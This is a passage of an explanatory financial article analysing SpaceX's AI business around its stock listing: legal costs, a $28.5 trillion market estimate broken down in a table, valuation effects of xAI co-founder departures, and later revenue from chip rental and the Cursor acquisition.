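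SpaceX emphasized computing power more than any of these products. It argued that the companies that could expand their computing fastest would lead in AI, and that it could build data centers faster and more cheaply than most. This argument was convenient for a company that had just lost its research founders but still had its chips and buildings. But utilization of those chips was very low in the spring, which showed how much their value depends on good engineers.

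### Legal claims

SpaceX expected legal battles inherited from Musk's AI and social media companies to cost it about $530 million, according to *SpaceX IPO filing filled with AI bets, Starship dreams, and Musk at the center*. That is a sixth of the AI business's 2025 revenue, but about six days of its capital spending at the early 2026 rate.

The larger risk was that a court or regulator would restrict the business. SpaceX disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children, and lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train its models. It also said it had obtained the permits for its gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, part of the Colossus 2 site. If a court canceled the permits, SpaceX would lose power it needs to run the data centers there.

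### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX estimated its "total addressable market" at $28.5 trillion. The term means the money all possible customers could spend on a type of product, whichever company they buy it from.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Starlink broadband and mobile | $1.6 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion |
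| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

The AI items, including advertising, come to about $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total. Business applications alone make up 80%. These are the products the Grok, coding and Macrohard divisions were supposed to build, so most of the claimed market was in areas where xAI was behind or had not yet released anything.

SpaceX's total excludes China and Russia. The rest of the world's economies produce roughly $90 trillion a year, so customers would have to spend an amount equal to about 30% of that output to reach the total. AI could make the world economy much bigger, but spending on this scale is a long way off.

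A revenue forecast needs two more numbers:

revenue = possible market × share of it that develops × SpaceX's share of sales

If a tenth of the $22.7 trillion market for business applications develops and SpaceX wins 2% of the sales, it would earn about $45 billion a year. If only a hundredth develops, it would earn $4.5 billion with the same share. The $22.7 trillion estimate is therefore almost no help in predicting what SpaceX will earn. In 2025, the AI business took in about one dollar for every $8,300 of its supposed market.

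SpaceX warned readers not to give such estimates "undue weight". It based the AI figures partly on outside projections of data center demand and partly on its own assumptions about prices and how heavily customers would use the chips.

### Did the departures hurt the sale?

Before the listing, SpaceX was reportedly expected to raise around $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *SpaceX IPO filing filled with AI bets, Starship dreams, and Musk at the center*. The largest previous offering, by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, raised less than $30 billion. SpaceX's final valuation of about $1.77 trillion was slightly above expectations. The sale was also on time, since Nolan had reported in February that Musk was aiming for June at the earliest.

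SpaceX was worth $1.25 trillion when it bought xAI in February. If the listing valuation includes $75 billion of new money, investors valued the existing business at about $1.7 trillion, or 36% more. All eleven xAI co-founders had left by the time of the listing, and investors could have read about their departures before buying shares.

The departures may still have cost shareholders money. Suppose they reduced xAI's value by a fifth, from $250 billion to $200 billion. That $50 billion loss would be less than 3% of SpaceX's valuation, too small to detect among everything else that changed that spring. In May, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year for computing power, nearly five times the AI business's revenue for 2025.

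Some of the cost may have come after the listing. SpaceX later bought Cursor with $60 billion of new shares, about 3.4% of its listing valuation. It might have wanted Cursor's customers and data even if all the founders had stayed, but a stronger coding division would have made it easier to refuse the price.

### Results since the listing

Investors were less forgiving once SpaceX began reporting results as a listed company. Its shares fell 8% around the first report even though earnings beat forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE.

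The AI business's revenue then grew very quickly. If Anthropic paid the full contracted fee from July to September, it contributed $3.75 billion. Cursor added $608 million after joining in mid-August. Without counting Grok or X, the two would total almost $4.4 billion in one quarter, which is more than the AI business's revenue for all of 2025 and over five times its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

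Google's full fee began in October and should add another $2.8 billion a quarter. SpaceX can therefore show investors an AI business with far higher sales than the one it described in May. But most of the growth comes from renting out chips and from a company it bought, and very little can have come from the four divisions that Musk presented in February.
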